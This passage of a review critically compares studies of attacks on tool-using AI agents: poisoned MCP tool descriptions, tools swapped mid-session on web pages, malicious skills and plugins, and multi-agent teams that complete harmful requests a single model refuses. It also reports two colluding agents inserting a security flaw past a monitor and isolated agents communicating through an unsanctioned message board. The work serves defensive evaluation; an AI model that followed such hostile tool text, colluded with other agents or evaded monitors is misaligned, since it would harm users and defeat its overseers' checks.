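| Claude Desktop | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Continue | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Langflow | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Cline | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Cursor | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues summarise this as a range from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. But if only full successes count, five of the seven applications have a rate of 0%. If partial successes also count, no application has a rate of 0%, and Claude Desktop's is 25%, the same as four others. Each application faced only four attacks, so a single verdict changes its rate by 25 percentage points.

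One attack directly tested interference between servers. A hostile tool claimed priority over tools from other servers and tried to record every use of them. Cursor let it do this without the user's knowledge. Claude Desktop didn't run the hostile tool automatically but would run it if the user asked, which the researchers counted as a partial success.

Huang and colleagues argue that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their results don't establish this, because Cursor ran with its default selection of models while Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those three each prevented three attacks and partly failed against one. That attack differed between applications, so the software does seem to matter, but the differences among the three are far smaller than the difference between 0% and 100%.

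### Whether stronger models are more vulnerable

Several of these studies conclude that stronger models are easier to attack because they follow instructions better. The data from 2025 offer some support. In Zhang and colleagues' results, utility under attack and attack success correlate at about 0.81 across the ten models. Zong and colleagues found a weaker correlation of 0.57 across 13 models.

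One explanation is that an attack needs a competent agent. Let *f* be the share of attacks that the model tries to carry out, and *c* the share of those that it manages to complete:

attack success rate = *f* × *c*

Suppose a weak model attempts half of the attacks and completes 30% of those, for an attack success rate of 15%. A stronger model that is fooled just as often but completes 90% of the attacks it attempts has a rate of 45%. If its developer then trains it to resist, so that it attempts only 10% of attacks, the rate falls to 9%. Greater capability therefore raises the rate unless resistance improves enough to compensate.

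Even the older results don't show a steady rise. *MCPTox* compares four sizes of Qwen3. With reasoning on, the attack success rate was 41.8% for the 8B model, 27.1% for 14B, 58.5% for 32B and 50.6% for 235B. Reasoning had a clearer effect, raising the rate by 22 to 35 points at every size. *MCP-ITP* (2026) reports that larger Qwen3 models were more vulnerable to its automatically written attacks. But the same attacks worked more often on GPT-3.5-turbo than on GPT-4o-mini, a newer and stronger model.

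In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) placed a hostile server next to legitimate ones and tested eight models on 32 cases. Average attack success rates ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The researchers call the greater vulnerability of stronger models a "paradox of capability", but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o, had a slightly lower rate of 98.0%. It is also puzzling that several models have a rate of 99.8% for one type of attack, since each model had only 160 runs in total and a single failure would give 99.4%.

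Results from newer models are the best evidence against a general rule that more capable models are more vulnerable. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 had the second-highest utility, but attacks on it succeeded less often than average. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted attacks far better than Amazon Nova Pro in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, and capability did not reliably predict resistance in the public competition.

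*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compares older and newer models on tools that web pages offer to an agent. Across five kinds of misleading description, the average attack success rate fell from 52.8% for GPT-4o to 37.2% for GPT-5.4, and from 26.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 17.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. But each newer model did worse than its predecessor on one kind of description. Two attacks that exploited the protocol instead of the wording still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time on average against the newer models.

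## Tool lists that change while the agent runs

In the multi-server tests, researchers mostly connected the servers before the agent started and kept the same tools until it finished. Many real agents gain, lose or replace tools partway through a job. A security review covers the tools present at the time, so the agent may later use tools that nobody has reviewed. Shaikh and Montaruli never registered a tool during a session, so better evidence comes from studies of web pages and installable skills.

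### Four ways to get a new tool

An MCP server may announce a changed tool list for ordinary reasons. *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a thread on the forum of the coding application Cursor, gives the example of a server that offers only a login tool at first and adds the user's own tools after login. A reviewer approves the tool descriptions the server returns on the day of the review, but when the agent runs, a tool with the same name may have a new description, new inputs or new code. The application may also fail to react to the server's notice of a change. The thread reports such a failure, although a reply points out that the notice may never have arrived.

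Other agents search a large catalogue and load only the few tools they need, which saves money and space in the prompt. Lebedel's *MCP Tool Bloat* reports that the 94 tool definitions on GitHub's MCP server take up about 17,600 tokens on every turn. A reviewer can approve the search method, and perhaps every tool in the catalogue, but not every set of tools the agent might load. There are about 8 trillion ways to pick five tools from a catalogue of 1,000. An attacker may also be able to manipulate the search if it ranks tools by descriptions that the tools' developers wrote.

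A web page can offer tools to a visiting agent through WebMCP, a new browser protocol. A shop's page might offer one tool that shows the cart and another that pays. The page registers these tools with JavaScript while it is open, and scripts from advertisers or other outside companies on the same page can register tools too. If a reviewer approved the shop's tools in May, that approval covers only what was registered at the time. WebMCP is also still changing, and was in a public trial in October 2026 (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

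Finally, a user can install a skill, a packaged set of instructions and scripts. The reviewer approves a folder of files, but an update can later replace any of them. Even without an update, the skill may run helper scripts or read stored notes that someone has changed since the review.

### Forty tested tools and ten new ones

Suppose a tester has tested all 40 of an agent's tools, alone and in every ordered pair and triple, and the agent gains ten more the next day. The tests don't cover the new tools or any combination that includes them.

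| What to test | Tested | Exist with 50 tools | Still covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tools | 40 | 50 | 80.0% |
| Ordered pairs | 1,560 | 2,450 | 63.7% |
| Ordered triples | 59,280 | 117,600 | 50.4% |

The attack success rate becomes uncertain too. Say that it was 5% across the 40 tools, with the same number of attacks on each. If attacks on the ten new tools succeed at an unknown rate *x*, the rate for all 50 is

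(40 × 5% + 10 × *x*) ÷ 50 = 4% + 0.2*x*

This could be between 4% and 24%. Even that range assumes that the new tools don't affect the old ones, which is doubtful because all the tool descriptions go into the same prompt.

Rewritten tools reduce coverage more than added ones, and they are harder to notice. If ten of the original 40 tools get new descriptions but keep their names, the list of names stays the same. But the test now covers only 30 of the 40 current tools (75%) and 870 of the 1,560 pairs (55.8%).

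The original "100% of tools tested" is still true of the tool list as it was on the day of the test, so a reader needs the date and a copy of the tool definitions to know what the figure covers. If the agent can load tools that anyone may publish at any time, the total is not fixed, and any percentage can go out of date.

### The MCP revision of 28 July 2026

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) stopped servers from revealing new tools in response to a call, which was one way that tool lists could change. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), one of the proposals behind the revision, describes a database server whose query tools appeared only after the agent had called a tool to connect. Under the current specification, a server's list must not depend on the connection or on the agent's earlier requests, so the database server has to list its query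 tools from the start. A query fails unless the agent includes an identifier from the connecting tool. Testers no longer have to work out which calls reveal more tools.

The revision also removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Sessions were a poor unit for describing a test because their length varied between applications. According to Alexander, ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open from launch until the user quit.

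Tool lists can still change over time, for example when a developer releases a new version, and they can differ between users with different permissions. For an honest server, a tester can identify a list by recording the server, the user's permissions and the time. A dishonest server can ignore the rules, but it may not need to, because they allow the list to depend on who is logged in. The server could return harmless tools to a tester's account and hostile ones to a customer's.

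The tester should also record the protocol version, because servers that haven't migrated can still reveal tools in response to calls, and some clients support both versions. Most servers should be easy to migrate. Alexander used a language model to classify 1,000 open-source server projects and found that 90% didn't use the session identifier in their own code.

Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) warns that a server may change its tools before the suggested caching period for its tool list ends. If the period is five minutes and a description changes after one, a client could use the old text for another four. A change notice would make the client refetch the list sooner, but under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a server may send these notices only to clients that have asked for them.

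A dated snapshot of a long tool list may also mix old and new tools in a combination that never existed, because the list arrives in several pages and the protocol doesn't guarantee that they all come from the same moment. When a client needs a consistent copy, the specification recommends fetching the whole list again from the beginning.

The changes to authorisation mainly protect logins. A client must store credentials separately for each login service and must not reuse them with another. If a login response includes the name of the service that issued it, the client must check that name. These rules make it harder to trick a client into giving one service's credentials to another, but a server with a valid login can still send a hostile tool description. Model Context Protocol also now requires web requests to carry the tool's name in a header. A mediator can therefore check the name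 without opening the message, but it can't tell from the name alone that the description has changed.

Without sessions, servers that need to remember something between calls give the model an identifier, or "handle", to pass back. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that an attacker who reads or plants a handle through prompt injection has a valid credential. This is a real danger for servers without a login, which can check only whether the caller has the handle. If a server with a login checks the caller's permissions on every call, as the specification recommends, a stolen handle is useless from another account. An attacker could still get the user's own agent to misuse the handle, but that was also possible with sessions.

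### Tools that change on a web page

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, from June 2026, tested attacks in which a hostile script changes the tools on a page. The researchers gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash four tasks: searching a knowledge base, sending a sales report, checking out at a shop and updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the hostile tool and task data reached the attacker's server.

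| Attack | Average attack success | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a legitimate tool | 94% | 18% |
| Registering first under a legitimate tool's name | 100% | 17% |
| Adding a tool with a misleading description | 59% | 81% |
| Hiding the misleading text in a very long description | 36% | 85% |
| Combining a misleading description with other changes | 61% | 85% |

The two most successful attacks usually stopped the user's task, so a user would probably notice something was wrong. The task stopped because the researchers' hostile tools didn't return what the next step needed. But a real attacker could return a normal-looking answer and let the task continue, as *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* acknowledges.

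The study's highest success rates are weak evidence about changes in the middle of a session, although it calls these attacks "mid-session". Registering first under a legitimate name happens before the session starts. In a separate timing test, replacing a tool succeeded 100% of the time if the attacker finished before the agent started, and never at three later points. The paper concludes that the replacement must come before the first tool call, but two of the three points where it failed were also before that call. In the main experiment, the replacement happened after a trigger during the task and still succeeded 94% of the time. The paper doesn't reconcile these results.

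Misleading tool descriptions provide better evidence of a risk during the session. They succeeded 82% of the time when the hostile tool appeared before the agent had seen any sensitive data, 62% when it appeared afterwards and 28% when it appeared just before the final action. A test that adds a tool at only one of these points could therefore give a very incomplete measure of the risk.

The researchers also studied the "read-only" hint, a label developers can put on a tool to indicate that it doesn't change anything. In one test, a hostile tool with this label and no misleading description succeeded 87% of the time on average. The researchers take this as evidence that the label is powerful by itself, but the tool also had a name that suggested an official business step, unlike the tool in the neutral comparison. In another test, an attack relying on the label succeeded only 6% of the time.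 The label may matter in combination with a convincing name, but the 87% shouldn't be attributed to the label alone.

In guidance also from June 2026, Chrome for Developers warns agent developers about the same two injection surfaces as the AgentDojo comparison: hidden instructions in tool definitions, and hostile text that trustworthy sites return, for example in user comments. It advises people who build tools to label those that return outside content as untrusted and those that change nothing as read-only. The read-only label is meant to help an agent decide when to ask the user for confirmation. This is sensible for honest sites, but a hostile script can apply the same label, so an agent shouldn't skip confirmation because of the label alone.

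All the results come from software that imitates WebMCP, with the agent running outside the browser. Chrome's own version may behave differently.

### Skills and other extensions

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 155 attack cases built from 47 ordinary tasks. The user's request is always harmless, and the hostile material is in the skill's instructions or in files around it, such as helper scripts, settings and stored memory. Each case has its own program that checks the files and records of the run for the specific harm the attacker wanted.

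| Agent program | Model | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
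| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |

GLM-5.1 was much more vulnerable in Codex than in Claude Code, with a difference of 26 cases, but for MiniMax-M2.7 the two programs differed by only one case. As in the framework studies, a general ranking of agent programs would be a poor predictor of how vulnerable a particular combination of model and program is.

The attacks are only part of the reason for the low completion rates. On 60 of the cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 completed the task 50.0% of the time without an attack and 31.7% with one. Attacks also succeeded in some runs where the agent completed the whole task, so completing the task is not evidence that the skill was safe.

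Attacks that used misleading context, such as false examples or reference material, were the most effective, succeeding 58.7% of the time on average. Attacks that tampered with the software running the task succeeded 19.2% of the time. A review that concentrates on a skill's code could therefore miss the more effective attacks in its text.

Jin and colleagues leave skills that change over a long deployment to future work. Their results show how agents behave with a hostile skill, but not how often a skill becomes hostile after approval or whether an agent would notice the change.

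*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing changes to the tool list. Of its 128 cases, 22 involve choosing, installing, updating or giving permissions to skills and plugins. The others cover settings, routine work, stored memory, high-impact actions and recovery from an incident. In each case the user sends three messages, and the attacker's instruction is in something the agent reads during the task. The researchers ran every case three times. The table shows attack success across all 128 cases for the four models they tested in all three agent frameworks.

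| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |

Settings were the weakest area in all three frameworks, and OpenClaw also remained vulnerable when agents handled extensions. OpenClaw ran on its lowest thinking setting, which may account for some of its higher rates. The frameworks also had different prompts and tools, so the comparison is between complete products. GPT-5.4 judged the results, and its verdicts on attack success matched fixed checks in 89.7% of 360 sampled runs.

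Bai and colleagues also measured how often hostile influence remained in memory, settings or extensions after the run. For GLM-5.2 in Nanobot, this happened in 18.8% of runs, although attacks succeeded in only 12.6%. So some attacks counted as failures still left something behind that could affect a later session. A test that resets the agent after every case, as this one did, can't measure how much harm that would eventually cause.

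Plugins can be more dangerous than skills because their code runs inside the agent's own process and can do harm without influencing the model. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran 406 attack tasks on real agent platforms. Malicious plugins succeeded 100% of the time on every platform without extra protection, whichever model the agent used, so choosing a more resistant model doesn't defend against them.

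### Pinning, signing, approval and smaller catalogues

Pinning means storing a fingerprint of a tool's definition when someone approves it. The framework compares the current definition with the fingerprint before each use and blocks the tool if they differ. This should reliably catch a rewritten description, since even a small edit changes the fingerprint. But it doesn't make the approved version safe, and it won't detect a change to the server's code if the description stays the same.

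A skill would need fingerprints for all its files. When Jin and colleagues removed supporting files that were essential to an attack, the success rate dropped sharply, so checking only the main instructions would leave an important gap. Stored memory is supposed to change during ordinary work, so an owner can't pin it in the same way. The main drawback of pinning is that every legitimate update needs another review. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* recommends checking a tool again whenever it changes, but the researchers didn't build or test this defence, so its effect on attack success and utility is unknown.

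A signed tool definition shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. Niu and colleagues list code signing among the protections that skills and plugins lack, and the MCP project's July 2026 list of changes doesn't include signatures for tool definitions. Signing would help against someone who tampers with an honest developer's tool. It wouldn't stop a dishonest developer from signing a hostile tool, though the signature could make it easier to block everything else that developer publishes. Developers would have to protect their signing keys, and users would have to decide whom to trust. None of these studies measured how many attacks signing would prevent.

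Asking users to approve every change lets them refuse, but they may stop reading the requests. If an agent has 50 tools and each changes once a month, the user gets 600 requests a year. In Liu's tests, approving every request let most of the attacks through. An agent's own judgement isn't a reliable substitute. Bai and colleagues found that agents in Nanobot often saved suspicious content after a later message described it as trusted. An approval should therefore apply to one exact version of a tool, not to its name or source.

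A smaller catalogue leaves less to review, but the agent can do less. SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with extra security, doesn't load plugins that come with skills. With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 22% of the time on SeClaw and 70% on the least protected platform. Niu and colleagues attribute this improvement partly to the missing features and partly to active defences. With Claude Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded about 22% of the time on every platform, so its users would lose features for almost no gain in overall security. Installing skills only from an official catalogue isn't enough either. According to Niu and colleagues, researchers have found more than 1,184 malicious skills in OpenClaw's official marketplace.

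An owner can also limit what a new tool may do. The WebMCP researchers tested two such limits. One rejected a tool that reused an existing name but came from a different source, and the other restricted the data that outside tools could receive. Each reduced the success rate of the attacks it targeted to 0%, even though the agent still called the hostile tool in most attempts. However, the researchers simulated the source labels and didn't test attacks adapted to the defences. In a real browser, a script from another company normally runs with the same permissions as the page that loads it, so a tool's true source may be hard to identify.

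The same idea can extend to other agents through a mediator that refuses every tool without a rule. In the example with 40 tested tools, the ten new ones would stay unusable until the owner reviewed them. The framework should also keep their descriptions out of the prompt until then.

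## Splitting one agent into several

The last of the four arrangements splits the mail agent into several agents, each with fewer tools and a shorter prompt. This also changes which agents see the user's request and which can refuse it. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, measured the effect on security by comparing single agents with teams on the same harmful requests.

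### Star, chain and mesh

In a star, a coordinating agent called the orchestrator receives the request and gives instructions to the other agents, called specialists. The specialists report to the orchestrator and never contact one another. For the mail task, the orchestrator would ask the reading agent for the messages, pick out the invoices and tell the filing agent what to save. In a chain, the agents work in a fixed order, and each receives the previous agent's output. A mesh has no orchestrator, and any agent can hand work to any other.

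The pattern in which agents are connected affects how much information each one gets. In the star pattern used in this study, a specialist starts each instruction with no context from earlier ones, and it receives the user's request only if the orchestrator copies it. Agents later in a chain receive what the previous agent passed on. Agents in a mesh can have access to the whole goal.

The researchers tested 13 configurations and varied the roles, the communication pattern and the agents' access to one another's history separately. AgentFence, by contrast, compared whole agent designs that differed in many ways at once. The requests came from three existing benchmarks, with 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, 160 requests for malicious code and 44 harmful tasks on a desktop computer. Six models took the browser test, three the desktop test and two the code test. Each run had one of four outcomes:

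- **Planning refusal:** the agents refuse before taking any step towards the goal.
- **Execution refusal:** the agents make a plan, but an agent that should carry it out refuses.
- **Harmful action:** an agent does something harmful, but the team doesn't reach the goal.
- **Harmful completion:** the team does everything the user asked.

The study's main measure is the share of runs that end in harmful completion.

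### GPT-4o alone and in teams

In one browser task, the user wanted an email that impersonated a supplier to get confidential information. GPT-4o refused when it worked alone. In a star with four specialists, the orchestrator (also GPT-4o) told one specialist to fill in the recipient, subject and text and another to press the send button, and none of the agents refused.

Over all 100 browser tasks, GPT-4o's harmful completion rate was 10% when it worked alone, 38% with two specialists, 27% with three and 31% with four. When the orchestrator passed its whole plan to a single worker, the rate was 5%, lower than for GPT-4o alone. The next table compares the three patterns, each with four specialists.

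| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160) | Desktop (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was the riskiest pattern in the browser and the least risky of the three for code. A developer who tested only browser tasks would choose a chain over a star, and that choice would more than double the harmful completion rate on code. The difference between star and chain is unlikely to be due to chance in either environment.

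Most of the smaller gaps mean little because they amount to only a few tasks. There were 44 desktop tasks, so each accounts for 2.3 percentage points, and the four desktop rates represent 2, 4, 7 and 6 tasks. In the browser, the mesh's apparent advantage over a single agent is only three tasks. Scoring errors add to the uncertainty, since language models judged the outcomes. After the researchers had corrected the errors they found, they spot-checked a tenth of the remaining logs and still found mismatches with the recorded outcome in 7% of those checked.

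The desktop result also depends on what counts as a successful attack. If every run with a harmful action counts, whether or not the team finished the task, attacks succeeded in 10 of 44 runs for the single agent, 7 for the star, 10 for the chain and 9 for the mesh. By that measure, splitting the agent didn't increase the risk. On code, the same measure moves the mesh slightly below the star (40.0% against 42.5%), while the chain remains the worst at 65.6%.

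### Newer models

The table shows harmful completion on the browser tasks for all six models. The columns for star, chain and mesh again use four specialists.

| Model | One agent | Star, two specialists | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
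| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% | 35% | 26% | 36% |

Rates for the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models changed by at most six points between a single agent and a team. Their recent release doesn't explain this on its own, because Qwen3-VL came out after Claude Sonnet 4 and its rate rose by 31 points with two specialists. The researchers credit stronger safety training for the difference, which seems likely, but they compared finished models and didn't vary the training.

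The code results are less informative about current models. The chain's 42.5% comes from GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. The only other model tested on code, GPT-5.4, completed at most 2 of the 160 requests in any configuration. GPT-5.4 completed a larger share of the harmful desktop tasks. It completed 5 of 44 alone and 7 when an orchestrator directed one worker, but this difference is too small to show that delegation increased the risk.

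*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing teams of agents, reran the browser tasks. It shares several authors with the ICML study. Qwen3-235B completed 17% of the tasks alone, 36% in a star and 22% in a mesh. GPT-5.4 stayed at or below 4% in every arrangement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at or below 5%. This supports the findings that the star is dangerous in the browser and that the effect is much smaller on well-trained models.

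### Ordinary performance is a poor guide

Developers normally choose between designs by measuring how well they do legitimate work. In the browser, GPT-4o completed 92.9% of 42 harmless tasks alone and between 95% and 98% with specialists. That measure would favor the teams with specialists, even though their harmful completion rates were roughly three to four times as high as the single agent's.

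Among the four arrangements in the first table, those that completed more harmless tasks in the browser also completed more harmful ones. The mesh completed the fewest of both, with 81.0% of the harmless tasks. Lower capability does not seem to be the only reason it was safer, because when the researchers let its agents see one another's full history, they completed 97.6% of the harmless tasks and still only 8% of the harmful ones. On code, by contrast, the single agent completed the most harmless tasks (58%) and the fewest harmful ones.

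### Does seeing less of the request explain the results?

The researchers suggest that a team is more dangerous when its agents see less of the user's goal. A specialist told only to fill in a form field has little reason to refuse. The problem resembles harmful sequences of harmless tool calls, but here a different agent makes each call. This explanation fits the browser results for GPT-4o, where the star did worst and the mesh, whose agents can see the goal, did best. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't isolated this cause, and several of their results don't fit it.

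Missing information can't fully explain the drop in refusals, because the orchestrator in a star receives the same request as a single agent and still refuses less often. In the browser, planning refusals fell from 75% with one agent to 45% in the star with four specialists. GPT-4o seems to refuse less when its job is to assign work, even when it can see what the work is for. The orchestrator's prompt may contribute to this, since it includes instructions to manage a team but none about safety.

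Seeing the whole goal also didn't reliably keep the agents in a mesh from completing harmful tasks. On code, the mesh's harmful completion rate was more than twice the single agent's and slightly higher than the star's. Even in the browser, Llama 70B was no safer in a mesh than in a star.

On code tasks, GPT-4o's harmful completion rate fell from 25.6% with two specialists to 23.8% with three and 17.5% with four, even though smaller roles should make the problem worse because each specialist sees less of the task. Several of the code specialists shared a code interpreter, while each browser specialist in the four-way split had its own kind of action. The way the developer divides the tools may therefore matter more than the number of agents.

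A more direct test used Qwen3-VL. The harmful completion rate was 23% when one worker received the whole plan for a browser task, and 11% when the worker received one step at a time and so saw less. Harmful actions occurred in 45% of runs with the whole plan and 44% with single steps, so the workers didn't become more cautious. The teams that worked step by step finished less often. They also completed fewer harmless tasks (85.7% against 100%), so some of their apparent safety was probably lower competence.

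The chain was safer than the star in the browser but much less safe on code. On code, its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program in that order, and planning refusals fell to 8.1%. The researchers think a harmful request looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the first agent, which received the request directly, apparently hardly ever refused either. Its role was to produce a design, which the model may have treated as less harmful than writing the code. Testing the same roles with different amounts of information could separate these effects.

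### Shared memory

If hidden context were the main problem, letting agents see more should reduce harmful completions. The researchers compared private memory with two alternatives. In one, each agent could also see its own earlier reasoning. In the other, every agent could see the whole team's actions and reasoning. The table gives GPT-4o's harmful completion rates.

| Test | Private memory | Own reasoning | Shared memory |
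|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, star | 31.0% | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Browser, mesh | 7.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Code, star | 17.5% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Code, mesh | 20.6% | 19.4% | 15.0% |
| Desktop, star | 9.1% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Desktop, mesh | 13.6% | 15.9% | 18.2% |

The researchers have summarised these results in two ways. In the first count, more memory helped in one of the six combinations, hurt in two and had no effect in three. In the second, which compares only private and shared memory, risk fell in one combination, stayed the same in one and rose in four. The second count matches the raw numbers in the table. In the first, the researchers treated small changes as no effect, but not quite consistently. They counted the browser star as unchanged when it went from 31 to 33 completed tasks, but the desktop mesh as worse when it went from 6 to 8.

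Neither count establishes a general effect, because even the largest change, ten tasks out of 160, could plausibly be chance. Results for other models are also mixed. With shared memory, Llama 70B's browser rate rose from 35% to 45% in the star but fell from 36% to 34% in the mesh. A developer might still choose shared memory for the mesh because it made the browser agents much better at legitimate work.

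### When the attacker isn't the user

All these results concern a malicious user who asks for something harmful, so they don't show which pattern best resists prompt injection, where the hostile text sits in an email or a tool description. Hiding context might even help against injection, as long as another agent's summary doesn't pass on the attacker's instruction. ORBIT's software can plant hostile text in files and tool outputs, but Hagag and colleagues report no results for those attacks.

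*MESA* (2026) tested attackers who corrupt one channel between agents at a time. In a customer service task, the average attack success rate was about 35% in a chain and 10% in a mesh. The facts needed for a decision were spread across the agents, so one false message could mislead the supervisor. In a debate task, where every agent had the question, the rate reached only 7%.

The mesh has an advantage in this test because it has more links. In a team of five, a chain has four links, while a full mesh has 20 if each direction counts separately. Corrupting one link therefore gives the attacker a much smaller share of the communication in a mesh than in a chain. An attacker who controls an agent can use all of that agent's links, so the agent's position matters.

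*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tested this with teams of six agents, one of which was the attacker. Attacks succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker was at the centre of a star, 24% when it was at the edge and 33% when all the agents could communicate with one another. If the attacker is equally likely to control any of the six agents, the average for the star is

(65% + 5 × 24%) ÷ 6 ≈ 31%

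That is almost the same as the fully connected team's 33%. A star is therefore a reasonable choice if the owner can protect the orchestrator especially well, but a bad one if the orchestrator is the agent most exposed to outsiders. A report that describes the team only as a "star" omits how exposed the orchestrator is, which matters most for this attack.

### A monitor and two colluding agents

Hagag and colleagues also tested attacks from inside a team of GPT-5.4 agents that were fixing bugs in the same software project. In one test, a compromised agent had secret instructions to add a security flaw while doing its normal work. In another, two agents colluded by making changes that each looked harmless but together created a flaw.

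A smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, monitored the agents by scoring every action for suspiciousness and blocking those that scored at least 0.5 out of 1. One version of the monitor was given only the current action, while the other was also given the agent's earlier messages. The researchers compared these monitors with a warning in the agents' prompts and with a "dual-LLM" design, in which a model without tools summarises tool outputs before the agent sees them. Each attack success rate comes from 50 runs.

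| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents | Bugs fixed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Monitor, current action only | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Monitor with history | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |
| Dual-LLM | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |

The monitor worked very well against a single compromised agent and made no measurable difference to collusion. Because the samples are small, the true effect on collusion could still be a reduction or an increase of up to 14 points. The monitor with history did no better, probably because it kept a separate history for each agent and so never compared the two changes. Its instructions may also have contributed, since the paper's list of suspicious signs covers injected text and compromised agents but not collusion.

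The monitor also blocked at least one action in 28% of the harmless tasks. The agents usually found another way to continue, so the number of bugs they fixed didn't fall significantly. A stricter threshold of 0.9 reduced false alarms from 27 to 3, but the compromised agent succeeded 30% of the time. All the attacks used fixed instructions, so the monitor hasn't been tested against an adaptive attacker.

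The collusion test also shows that a diagram of a team's message channels can be incomplete. The two agents had instructions to coordinate only through comments and notes in the shared project files, so removing a direct message channel wouldn't have separated them. Isolation can also fail without anyone planning it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

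## What an evaluation needs to say about the system it tested

The owner of another agent can use a published attack success rate only if they know which of the study's conditions also apply to theirs. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) compared the conditions of 22 attack studies and 11 benchmarks. Sixteen of the studies and ten of the benchmarks tested single agents, and only seven studies tested a defence. Researchers used the term "attack success rate" for anything from producing forbidden text to changing an outside system. All 22 studies had released at least some code, data or attack texts, so other studies may well be harder to check.

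### Nine studies side by side

The table compares nine of the studies from earlier sections. "Built in" means the researchers supplied the tools as part of the test. A question mark means the published account is unclear on a point or its figures disagree.

| Study | Tool set | Servers | Mediator | Surfaces | Attempts | Success | Errors and inapplicable tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Fixed | Built in | None | Tool outputs | One prewritten text | Attacker's goal reached | All 629 cases count |
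| Sakib and colleagues | Fixed | Built in | None | Outputs and descriptions | One prewritten text | Attacker's goal reached | All 6,830 attempts count |
| Public competition | Fixed | Built in | None, vendors' filters off | One email, file or web page | Many, with feedback | Harmful action, usually also hidden from the user | Unsubmitted failures count |
| CaMeL, tested by Ma and colleagues | Fixed | Built in | CaMeL | Tool outputs | Six rounds of rewriting | Attacker's goal reached | All 389 cases count |
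| AgentFence | Same for all designs where possible | Built in | Depends on the design | Any text the agent processes | Several turns | Any of five kinds of break | ? A cross can mean "untestable" or "resisted" |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | Fixed | Two, one hostile | None | Mostly descriptions | One prewritten text | Suspicious call sent or request received | Leaves out errors and skips |
| MCPTox | Fixed | One real server plus a poisoned tool | None | Descriptions | Prewritten text | Model proposes a call that serves the attacker | Leaves out invalid outputs; number of cases ? |
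| HarnessRisk | Extensions can change in some cases | Built in | Depends on the framework | Material read during the task | Three runs of three messages | Verdict of GPT-5.4 | ? Rates don't fit the number of runs |
| *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* | Fixed | Built in | None | The user's own request | One run | Team completes the harmful request | All 304 requests count |

Several entries in the last column come from arithmetic. For example, GPT-4o's 47.7% on AgentDojo is 300 of 629 cases, so no cases seem to be missing. HarnessRisk ran 128 cases three times each, for 384 runs, but five of the twelve rates for the models tested in all three frameworks don't correspond to a whole number of successes out of 384. Some runs may be missing, or the rates may have been averaged within categories first.

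Only one of the nine studies lets the agent's extensions change, only CaMeL tests a mediator, and no study does both. The table therefore has no figure for the mail agent that loads a sixth tool while a mediator checks its calls, although many owners will want to run a similar system.

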